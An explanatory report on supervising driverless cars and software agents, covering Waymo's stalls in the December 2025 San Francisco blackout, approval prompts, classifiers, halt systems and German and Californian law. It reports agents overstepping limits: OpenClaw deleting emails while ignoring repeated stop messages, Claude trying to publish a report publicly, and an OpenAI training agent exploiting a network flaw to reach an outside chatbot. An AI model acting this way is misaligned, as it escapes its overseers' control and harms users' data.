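On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights began to fail as early as noon. Waymo (2026) reported to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

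Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a supervisor a request to confirm that it may cross. The cars usually keep making their own decisions while a request is open, but at the dark lights they waited for the answer. The filing says this caused few problems for the first few hours.

The city's experience was worse. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the fire, police and emergency departments, reports that firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so that other crews could get in. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power, but it kept offering rides.

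At about 5 p.m. the number of confirmation requests rose well above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited for them at dark intersections. An ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. came upon a disabled Waymo on the way. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:28 and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

During power outages in San Francisco, firefighters set out at 5:32 p.m. for a fire near Grant Avenue. The first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo blocked the street for another crew. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. At 5:46, Mayor Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, about the blocked fire truck. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), a reprint from the San Francisco Chronicle, reports that time and a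 total of five messages from the mayor in three hours.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and sent its cars to park or return to their depots. The streets did not clear at once, and the city received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m. At 8:24 p.m. Mawakana wrote to Lurie that the places he had named were clear and that every car had pulled over or was heading back. Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

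The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Between noon and 11 p.m., they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. In over 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the rest, at least 63 cases according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). There were 829 cars in the area, so they averaged about two stops each. SFCTA's summary refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops.

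Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. They were also handling about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day. During another emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had made five calls to the hotline lasting 38 minutes and got no effective response.

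The city identified 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymos blocked buses or other transit vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. SFMTA considers these figures too low because its staff put keeping transit running ahead of recording incidents. First responders documented at least four cases in which they moved cars themselves, while Waymo knew of two.

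### Explanations and criticism

Waymo attributes the stops to a spike in confirmation requests and the backlog it created. The company had introduced these requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's staff told a city hearing on March 2, 2026, that the company had not suspended service sooner because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quotes the company's incident manager, Sam Cooper, as saying "we did not perform well."

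Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that the cause seemed to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. He also called the failure "entirely foreseeable," Smart Cities Dive reports.

Smith suspects that Waymo handled its queue badly. He has seen companies in this industry use poor systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone. He also noticed that some Waymos were blocking others, so staff may have had to free particular cars first, which is difficult with a system that treats each car separately. Engineering professor William Riggs, quoted by Mass Transit, instead blamed the confirmation step and argued that the cars should have been allowed to cross without it.

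A rough calculation gives some support to Smith's suspicion. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required a confirmation within a single hour, that would have been 1.9 requests a second. Seventy people taking 20 seconds per request could have answered 3.5 a second, so the number of crossings doesn't explain the backlog under these assumptions. At 60 seconds per request, however, the same staff could have answered only 1.2 a second and would have fallen behind. Fewer people may have been on duty in December, and the traffic jams may have produced many other requests. Waymo has not published the figures that would settle this.

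| | Known | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | They rose sharply at about 5 p.m. | How many there were |
| Answers | They took longer than usual | How long they took |
| Stops | 1,593 lasted at least two minutes | How many were at dark signals, and the average and longest duration |
| Obstruction | The city recorded 42 incidents | How long disabled cars blocked traffic |
| Staff | About 70 were on duty in February 2026 | How many were on duty that evening |

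The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance (2026), whose members compete with Waymo, listed several of these gaps in its own filing. Waymo had at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. That number could also overstate or understate the harm. Waymo points out that it includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as a congested merge. The taxi drivers object that it leaves out shorter stops, which can also cause long backups when the lights are out.

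At the March hearing, according to SFCTA, Waymo declined to give its ratio of remote staff to cars, although it had published both numbers two weeks earlier. It also declined to say when it would increase its capacity.

### Sorting the queue

The easiest remedy is to answer requests by urgency instead of order of arrival. If 45 of the 900 waiting cars are blocking an ambulance or an intersection, the staff can answer all 45 in about 13 seconds. The other 855 cars wait at most 13 seconds longer.

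The software can sort the whole queue by dividing the harm each car does per second by the time its request will take, and putting the highest result first. A car that costs others $50 a second and needs 60 seconds of attention scores 0.83, so it goes ahead of one that costs others 50 cents a second and needs 20 seconds, which scores 0.025. If the estimates are right and each car's harm per second stays constant, this order gives the lowest total cost for the requests already waiting.

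The estimates are the weak point, because a car that has not detected the ambulance behind it will give a low one. The system therefore also needs outside reports, and in San Francisco the people calling with them were stuck on hold. A separate hotline team would keep the two queues from delaying each other, though it would have some idle time on quiet days. The system should also take the cars' locations into account when it sorts requests. The taxi drivers' filing includes a photograph of at least 10 Waymos lined up on one street. If the first car in such a line is blocking the rest, answering its request may make nine others unnecessary.

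SFCTA reports that Waymo has since created a kind of triage system and given its hotline staff more training. But triage doesn't add capacity, so if requests keep arriving at 5 a second, the less urgent cars will wait longer and longer, and some will become urgent.

### One answer for the whole fleet

When hundreds of cars send requests about the same blackout, one person can answer all of them. Waymo can now mark a region as having no power, which gives its cars the reason the traffic lights are dark. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports the company's claim that cars in a regional outage don't need to send requests about dark lights. Waymo has also installed an alert for sudden increases in these requests.

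This remedy helps most when the questions are alike, but it concentrates the risk. Suppose a supervisor is wrong 2 percent of the time. If the staff answer 900 cars separately and their mistakes are independent, about 18 answers will be wrong. If they give all 900 cars one shared answer, there is a 2 percent chance that it will be wrong for every car. The average number of mistakes is the same, but 900 cars making the same mistake at once could paralyze a city.

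When a supervisor gives many cars the same answer, it should cover only the fact they share. A supervisor can establish that power is out in a district, but not that a particular crossing is free of pedestrians, so each car still has to check that its own light is dark and that it is safe to go. The answer also needs an expiry time, since power returns block by block, and a second person should approve it.

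### Asking less when the queue is long

Under the earlier rule for asking, an agent should ask less often as the wait gets longer. If the wait grows from 10 to 257 seconds, the chance of error at which the car at the cones should ask rises from 0.57 to 1.8 percent.

This still counts only the car's own wait. If the surge has just ended, with 900 requests waiting and new ones arriving at 2.45 a second, the queue will last another 14 minutes and about 2,100 more requests will arrive in that time. One extra question delays each of them by 0.29 seconds, or 600 seconds altogether, which costs $300 at 50 cents a second. With this cost included, the car should ask only if its chance of being wrong is above 4.8 percent. The control center can send its cars the current cost of a question, since they cannot calculate it from their own surroundings.

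A higher threshold for requesting help leads to more mistakes. Cars will proceed in cases where a supervisor would have helped, and they will do so in unusual conditions, where their estimates of their own reliability are least trustworthy. The taxi drivers' filing cites online reports of Waymos driving through dark intersections without stopping during the blackout. These reports are anecdotes, but they describe the kind of failure that a higher threshold could make more common. Some mistakes, such as passing a school bus that is letting children off, are so dangerous that a car should keep waiting for a supervisor even when the queue is long.

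### Taking cars off the road

A company can also reduce the number of requests by withdrawing cars. If all cars send requests equally often, withdrawing 30 percent of them cuts requests from 5 a second to 3.5, which stops the queue from growing. To clear 900 waiting requests within ten minutes, the company would have to withdraw 60 percent.

Each minute of delay adds another 90 requests, and a withdrawal takes effect slowly. Cars with passengers have to finish their trips or find a place to let people out, and every car that heads for a depot may have to cross more dark intersections. In San Francisco, reports of trouble peaked after the suspension. It may be better to have most cars park nearby instead, if there is room.

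Refusing new rides loses fares and strands passengers, at a time when other transport may also have failed. Because a false alarm is expensive, companies will be tempted to wait. An automatic trigger avoids that temptation. For instance, the company could stop accepting new rides in a district once its requests have taken up 80 percent of the available capacity for two minutes. Passengers would lose some rides during surges that would have ended on their own.

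### Keeping people in reserve

A company needs 100 people to keep up with 5 requests a second, and 143 if they are to be busy no more than 70 percent of the time. At an illustrative $30 an hour, having 30 extra people on duty around the clock costs $7.9 million a year, most of it for time spent waiting.

People on call are cheaper but arrive late. If they take 15 minutes to log in, 1,350 requests will be waiting by then. Thirty people would only stop the queue from growing, while 60 would clear it in another 15 minutes. The company could also train staff with other duties, such as answering passengers' questions, but passengers need those staff most during the same emergencies. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, called on Waymo to expand its staff and have access to a much larger workforce in emergencies.

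Reserve staff are most useful when each scene needs its own answer. After an earthquake, one street might be full of rubble and the next full of people, so a person would have to look at each. But Smith points out that Waymo's cars could not have received any help if the blackout had also taken down all wireless communications. A company that relies on reserve staff therefore needs a second way to reach its cars.

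## Approvals and interruptions for software agents

A software agent's help request reaches the supervisor almost instantly, but the supervisor may be in a meeting or asleep. The delay usually does little harm, because a paused program doesn't block an ambulance the way a stopped driverless car can.

Taking over, on the other hand, is often impractical. A programmer can finish one agent's task by hand, but an agent may run dozens of commands while a person reads one, and many copies can work at once. OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A supervisor cannot take over the work of that many agents, but in practice can approve, refuse, redirect or stop them.

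### From proposal to action

The language model inside a software agent acts by writing requests to use tools, for example to run a command or edit a file. Ordinary software around the model carries out these requests, and it can hold a request until a rule or a person releases it.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs each proposed action through a series of checks. Users and companies can write deny rules, which block matching actions in every mode, even the one that bypasses approval prompts, according to Anthropic's *permission modes*. They can also write allow rules, which approve matching actions. Claude Code allows some harmless actions without a rule, such as reading a file in the agent's working folder. If none of the checks approves or blocks an action, the software asks a person. In "dontAsk" mode, it denies the action instead, which suits an agent that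 works at night with nobody there to answer.

OpenAI's Codex starts from a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network. OpenAI describes the sandbox as one of two layers. The other is an approval policy, which determines when the agent has to ask for approval, and OpenAI lists three common ones.

| Policy | When Codex asks |
|---|---|
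| "untrusted" | Before it runs any command outside a trusted set |
| "on-request" | When it needs to go beyond the sandbox |
| "never" | Never |

The effect of setting approvals to "never" depends on the sandbox. An agent that never asks can do anything the user's account allows if it has no sandbox, while a tight sandbox stops it from reaching the network or changing files outside the sandbox. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of how well a system protects its user.

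If a person has to decide, the agent must pause. The program can just wait while the user is at the screen, but the user might close the laptop or take a day to reply. *Auto Mode*, a third-party guide to Claude Code, describes a feature for such cases. A hook, a small program that runs before each action, can return "defer," which pauses the session at that action until someone resumes it. According to skills.sh's *auto mode*, Claude Code exits and passes the pending action to another application, which shows it to a person, for instance in a Slack message. That application later resumes the session by its identification number, and no program has to keep running in the meantime.

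A person's approval should apply only to the action they saw. If an agent gets approval to delete a folder called "old" and then rewrites its command to delete "archive" as well, it needs to ask again. The software can enforce this by storing the approved command word for word and comparing it with the one about to run.

Conditions may also have changed since the request, so the software has to check more than the wording. When a deferred session resumes in Claude Code, the hook evaluates the action again. Developers can use this step for a last check, but they have to decide what it covers. A hook that checks only the type of action will let a stale approval through.

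### A migration that waits eight hours

Pausing is harmless only if the agent leaves everything in a usable state. A database migration, which changes the structure of a database that may be in constant use, shows what this requires. The figures in this example are illustrative.

An online shop stores order prices in dollars, and its programmers want a software agent to convert them to whole cents, because computers can make small rounding errors with fractions. The table of orders has 4 million rows. The agent may do anything it can undo, but it needs approval to delete the old column of dollar prices. It asks at 11 p.m., and the person responsible answers at 7 a.m.

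A badly designed agent might do all the work in one transaction, a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. It adds the new column, converts the prices, and asks for approval before closing the transaction. In many databases, a change to a table's structure locks the table until the transaction ends, so the shop cannot record orders while the agent waits. At 20 orders a minute, the shop loses 9,600 by morning.

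A better agent divides the migration into short steps, each of which leaves the shop working.

| Time | What the agent does | If it stopped here |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 p.m. | Adds an empty column for cents | The shop ignores the column |
| 10:05 p.m. | Makes the shop write each new price to both columns | New orders have both prices |
| 10:15 p.m. | Converts the old prices, 10,000 rows at a time | Some old orders have no price in cents yet, but the shop still reads dollars |
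| 10:50 p.m. | Compares the columns and makes the shop read cents | The old column is intact |
| 11:00 p.m. | Asks to delete the old column and pauses | The old column is intact |
| 7:00 a.m. | Receives approval, checks again and deletes the column | The migration is complete |

Converting 10,000 rows at a time takes 400 batches. If each takes 5 seconds, the conversion lasts 33 minutes, but no row stays locked for more than 5 seconds. Before it pauses, the agent should release anything else that colleagues may need, such as a test server it has reserved.

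The agent should record in a file or database which steps it has finished, what it has checked, and the exact command that awaits approval. It should not rely on its conversation with the user for this, because the program may crash and some agents shorten long conversations to make room for new text. A new copy of the agent can then use the record to continue the work later.

The steps also have to be safe to repeat. A connection can break after the database has made a change but before the agent receives the confirmation, so the agent can't tell whether the change went through. If it had multiplied the prices by 100 within the old column, a $12.99 shirt would have become 1,299 cents, and a second attempt would have made it 129,900 cents, or $1,299. Calculating the new column from the old one gives 1,299 cents however often the agent tries. Retrying an email or a payment could send it twice,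 so the agent should give each one a unique number that lets the receiving system discard duplicates.

Overnight, the agent can change the monthly sales report to read from the new cents column, which will exist whether or not the supervisor approves the deletion. But it should not yet remove the code that updates the old column, because if the supervisor refused the deletion, the shop would be left with a column of outdated prices.

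If no one answers, the agent leaves the old column in place. The column takes up a negligible 32 megabytes, at 8 bytes per row, so the agent can treat silence as a refusal for as long as necessary. It might send one reminder the next day.

When the approval arrives at 7 a.m., the agent has to check that the two columns still match, that a recent backup exists, and that nothing has used the old column since 11 p.m. If a colleague started a report overnight that still reads dollar prices, the agent should leave the column alone and ask again, naming the report.

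If the agent needed separate approval for each of its five changes, and each answer took eight hours, it would wait 40 hours. Standing permission for the four changes it can undo would reduce the wait to eight hours.

Waiting is sometimes more harmful. If the shop's website is down and the agent has found the cause, eight hours without a reply could lose the shop more money than the migration would ever save. The supervisor can prevent this by deciding in advance which emergency steps the agent may take alone, such as switching back to the previous version of the website.

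### How often people approve, interrupt and get asked

The best public data on how people supervise software agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code by default asked users to approve each action. It counts work in turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question, or is interrupted.

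| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude ran without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

In the first row, newer users had completed fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users about 750. In the second row, newer users had completed about 10.

Anthropic interprets these figures as a change of strategy, in which beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more corrections. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions catch the mistakes that matter most.

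Users interrupted Claude most often to correct it or give it missing technical information, which accounted for 32 percent of interruptions. In another 17 percent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 7 percent came from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the software. Of these reasons, this is the closest to direct control.

Claude also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops). It also stopped to clarify a vague request (13 percent) and to request passwords or other access (12 percent). Only 11 percent of stops were to get approval, so formal approvals are a small part of what the agent needs from a person.

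The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nobody can be expected to watch a screen attentively for that long, so it has become more important that users can receive the agent's questions and interrupt it from elsewhere.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions, and only 0.8 percent seemed to be irreversible ones, such as emailing a customer. Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved, so the 73 percent is probably too high. People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones, perhaps because approving every step becomes impractical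 when a task has many.

If software could reliably identify the 0.8 percent of actions that are irreversible, a person supervising 500 actions a day would have to approve only four. But these actions are hard to identify reliably. A command to delete a database is easy to recognize, but uploading a file can be just as irreversible if the file contains a password.

### Why prompts stop working

People who see many prompts tend to approve them out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. This doesn't prove that users are careless, because most of the commands are probably harmless. How many dangerous commands they catch would be a better measure of how carefully they review.

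To measure how often people refuse dangerous commands at approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. Auto mode, in which a program called a classifier sorts actions into safe and risky, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

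The testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain the decline, but not why the testers missed about 83 percent at the start. Some may not have understood the commands or may have assumed that nothing could go wrong in a test environment. People working on their own projects have more to lose and might look more closely, though they may also be in more of a hurry.

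Anthropic was testing its own product, and it gives no matching figure for how many harmless commands the classifier blocks. That figure matters because a classifier that blocked every command would catch 100 percent of the harmful ones. Even so, the difference between the classifier and the testers is large. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the share caught from 89 to just under 90 percent.

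Such prompts can be inefficient. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes 5 seconds to answer. A user then spends 83 minutes on prompts for every dangerous command. If the user catches 13.6 percent of these commands, each catch takes about 10 hours of answering prompts.

Frequent prompts also encourage people to switch them off. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses prompts, and 62 percent of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly half of command-line users have written their own rules allowing certain commands. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which is hardly narrower than allowing every command.

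### Fewer prompts, grouped prompts and automatic screening

The simplest way to reduce approval prompts is to let the agent work freely where it can do little harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the older default, in which Claude asked before every file edit and shell command. A sandbox makes most of these requests unnecessary. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs to do. A sandbox also can't help with tasks that must change something outside it, such as deleting a column in the shop's live database.

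Another approach is to group many small decisions into one larger one. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they are shown, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests people read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste. The figure doesn't show that they would notice one dangerous step among ten sensible ones.

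Suppose an agent needs approval to delete 12 old branches. One prompt that lists all 12, with the date of each branch's last change, is easier to judge than 12 separate prompts. But if someone changed one of the branches yesterday, the agent should ask about it separately, because the reviewer could easily miss it among the other 11. The approval should also cover only the named branches, because an approval to "clean up the repository" would leave the agent to decide what that includes.

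The newest approach lets software answer most approval prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then usually finds a safer way or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user decided what to do next. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, since an agent that keeps getting blocked has probably misunderstood something.

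Codex has a similar feature. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that reviews the main agent's requests to leave the sandbox, while the sandbox's limits stay the same. According to OpenAI, the reviewer looks for actions such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords, weakening security settings, or causing irreversible damage. OpenAI uses a separate agent because the main one is trained to complete the user's task and may treat an approval as another obstacle.

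OpenAI reports that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with this reviewer than with manual approval. The reviewer approves about 99 percent of the requests it reviews. This rate alone, like the 97 percent approved by people, does not show whether the right requests are refused.

Screening can also make the remaining prompts more useful. In the illustrative case where one command in 1,000 is dangerous, suppose a classifier flags 89 percent of the dangerous commands and 1 percent of the harmless ones. A person who reviews everything it flags sees about 11 prompts instead of 1,000, and roughly one in 12 is dangerous, so each is worth a minute of review. However, the person never sees the 11 percent of dangerous commands that the classifier misses.

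Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using an AI model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with testers, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

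In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, the ones customers depend on. The deletion in the migration example is such a change, so the agent should still ask the supervisor about it, even though automatic screening is a reason to ask about fewer actions overall.

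### Stopping an agent from a distance

Users who no longer approve each action depend more on being able to interrupt the agent. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, could not use her phone to stop an agent running on her Mac mini. She had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. When she connected her main inbox, the agent began deleting emails.

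Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's post and describes her screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, the last time in capital letters, but it kept issuing commands to clear out old emails. She then ran to the Mac mini and stopped it there.

TechBriefly reports that the agent deleted more than 200 emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete them. Both rely on Yue's account. Some of the emails may have been recoverable, because one command in the screenshot refers to moving emails to the trash, and many email services keep trashed messages for a while.

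Yue says her main inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room. She says her instruction to wait was lost as a result. Her account explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it ignored her messages. The program may have held them until the model finished its current work, or the model may have read them and carried on.

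In either case, the requirement to ask existed only as text in the conversation. If the agent had been able to read emails but had needed separate approval to delete them, losing the instruction would have done no harm. Her stop messages had the same weakness because they could work only if the model read and obeyed them, whereas other ways of stopping an agent do not depend on its cooperation.

| Way to stop the agent | What it acts on | What can go wrong |
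|---|---|---|
| Sending a message | The model's next decision | The model reads the message late or ignores it |
| Ending the program | The computer it runs on | The user can't reach the computer, or other copies keep running |
| Withdrawing access | The mailbox or database | The agent can still use other accounts |
| Cutting off the model's output | The servers that run the model | Commands already under way continue |

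A user with only a phone needs at least one of the last three to work remotely. For an email agent, the easiest might be a button that withdraws its access to the mailbox. That also works if several copies of the agent share the same access.

OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that can cut off model output in its own research jobs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes safeguards from training to release, including a halt order that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job that runs a model, and the 35 seconds start when someone decides to stop or pause a job. The limit does not apply to agents that customers run on their own computers, so it would not have helped Yue.

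The halt order works at the servers that produce the model's output, so it works even if researchers have not built a stop function into each program. 日本時事新聞 reports that the delay arises because the servers briefly store a job's permission to run instead of checking it continuously, and that OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero. In 35 seconds, an agent that takes one action a second can take 35 more actions, and 10,000 such agents can take 350,000.

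Deciding to stop an agent can take much longer than stopping it. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job was not stopped for two and a half hours. It is unclear how much of that time was spent deciding. If most of it was, a faster halt order would have made little difference. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so stopping the job in that case no longer depends on how quickly a person responds.

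The system also stops all model output if Control Room fails. This protects against an agent running unsupervised, but a fault in one central system can then halt research across the company. That risk is reasonable for software agents, whose work can usually wait. In a fleet of robotaxis, the same design could leave every car stopped in the street at once.

Even for software, an abrupt stop can do damage if it leaves a change half finished. Cutting off the model's output during the shop's migration would not stop a database command already running. With batches of 10,000 rows, the current batch would finish within 5 seconds, no new one would start, and the shop would keep working. The agent could later resume from its saved position. If it had instead been converting the prices in place without recording its progress, someone would have to work out which of the 4 million prices were already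 in cents.

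## Legal duties, audits and tests

A supervisor who gives a wrong answer can contribute to a crash without touching the controls. Whether the law treats that person as a driver affects who needs a license, who pays for the damage, and what an injured person has to prove.

### Is answering a question driving?

In their letters to Senator Markey, the companies write that the vehicle stays in control of the driving while it gets help, except in the rare cases when Tesla's staff take direct control. Interiano compares Aurora's specialists to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo rejects Markey's comparison of its staff to aircraft dispatchers, because those dispatchers follow a flight throughout, while Waymo's staff answer one request and then return to a pool to wait for the next.

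In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman argues that a person can do part of the driving even when the car is in charge of it. If the car needs the color of a traffic light and a person supplies it, that person has done part of the driving task. Waymo told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that such information is "just one additional input" to the car. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also only one of many inputs to a modern car's computer.

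SAE International's standard J3016 partly supports Koopman, because it defines the driving task to include recognizing objects and events. His suggestion that a Waymo may drop to Level 2 while it requests help is less convincing. Level 2 requires a person to watch the road constantly and be ready to intervene, and a supervisor who receives a single question does not do this.

The supervisor's duties should probably depend on whether the car can check their answers. A car can usually check a suggested path, but it may have to rely on a person to identify the color of a traffic light. Questions about signals therefore call for well-qualified staff, though almost anyone can confirm that a cabin is clean. Koopman thinks the real question is whether the car and its remote assistant are safe enough together.

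In his essay *Backroom Drivers*, the legal scholar Matthew Wansley calls everyone who helps a vehicle from a distance a "remote facilitator" and considers the role safety-critical whether or not the person can steer. Solum (2026) reproduces the essay's abstract in *Wansley on Backroom Drivers*. Wansley wants regulators to uncover unreasonable risks early but let companies choose how to manage them. He proposes adversarial audits, in which an auditor tries to make the system fail; simulated emergencies; and emergency geofencing, which keeps cars out of a particular area.

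### High-level rescue in German law

Germany's Road Traffic Act provides for high-level rescue. Since 2021 it has allowed Level 4 vehicles to operate in approved areas with a "technical supervisor" in place of a driver. The supervisor must be a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve maneuvers for it to carry out. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), sets out the rules.

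Suppose cones block a car's lane and the only way past them crosses a solid line. Since driving on would break a traffic rule, the car must first put itself into a minimal risk condition. It then sends the technical supervisor possible maneuvers and data for judging the situation. The supervisor can release one of these maneuvers or specify another. The car must check any maneuver the supervisor specifies. If the maneuver would endanger people, the car must refuse it and stay in, or return to, a minimal risk condition.

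German law defines that condition more strictly than J3016. The car must stop in the safest possible place and switch on its hazard lights, whereas J3016 also accepts an ordinary stop in a traffic lane. The car must also reach this condition by itself if its radio link breaks or an intruder gains access to the link.

The act treats commands to stop differently from commands to go. The technical supervisor or a passenger can deactivate the car at any time, and the act has no provision for the car to refuse. After deactivation, the car still moves to the safest place it can find. The act's list of required abilities doesn't include a separate command to stop on the spot, which a supervisor would need if a pedestrian were under the car.

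If the technical supervisor never answers, the car remains stopped, which may block an ambulance. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance by the transport ministry (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr), normally requires the supervisor to investigate why the car stopped and document the result before ending the minimal risk condition. If the stationary car endangers or obstructs traffic, however, it must leave the road immediately, and the investigation follows, using the stored data. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must take over and drive the car manually until it is repaired.

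The ordinance also requires a technical supervisor to have a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, automotive or electrical engineering, training by the manufacturer, and a driver's license for the relevant class of vehicle. The supervisor may delegate work to people with at least three years' experience in transport or the automotive field. They must train at least once a year and pass a practical test with simulated malfunctions.

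The vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it, must show that someone can release maneuvers and deactivate the vehicle at all times within the operating area. If that is no longer certain, the authority must withdraw the area's permit. But the ordinance's provisions on the permit and the supervisor set neither a maximum response time nor a limit on how many vehicles one person may supervise. In a surge of requests like the one during the San Francisco blackout, it would be debatable whether a release that arrives after ten minutes still counts as available "at all times."

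### Germany's separate rules for remote driving

Remote driving comes under its own ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung* (2025). The remote driver is legally the driver while controlling the vehicle or supposed to be controlling it. The ordinance also defines delay in meters, as the distance the vehicle covers without the driver's control because of data transmission time.

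| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the vehicle's movements | The vehicle | The person |
| Main qualifications | Technical degree or certificate, manufacturer's training, license | Aged 21 or over, European license held for three years, training by the keeper |
| Fault after a crash | The injured person has to prove it | The law presumes it, and the driver can rebut it |

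In both cases the keeper is liable for a crash even without being at fault, so an injured person can usually claim from the keeper's insurer without establishing what the supervisor did wrong. The law firm CMS explains this liability for remote driving in its guide *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*. Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observe that the 2021 act places responsibility mainly on keepers and gives them duties that a private owner could hardly fulfill.

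The remote driver and the equipment must also be in Germany. Because remote driving is new there, the keeper must commission independent research into its effects on traffic and on remote drivers, with a final report after 36 months.

### Rules in the US, the UK and the EU

California's rules concentrate on emergencies. AB 1777, a 2024 law whose main duties took effect on July 1, 2026, requires companies to have a dedicated phone line for emergency responders. When officials send an emergency geofencing message, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid the area. That limit applies only to giving the instruction, which a car that is already stuck may be unable to follow. AI Directory's *First responders say Waymo robotaxis delays emergencies* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles also planned to require companies to answer first responders' calls within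 30 seconds, which would rule out long holds like those during the blackout.

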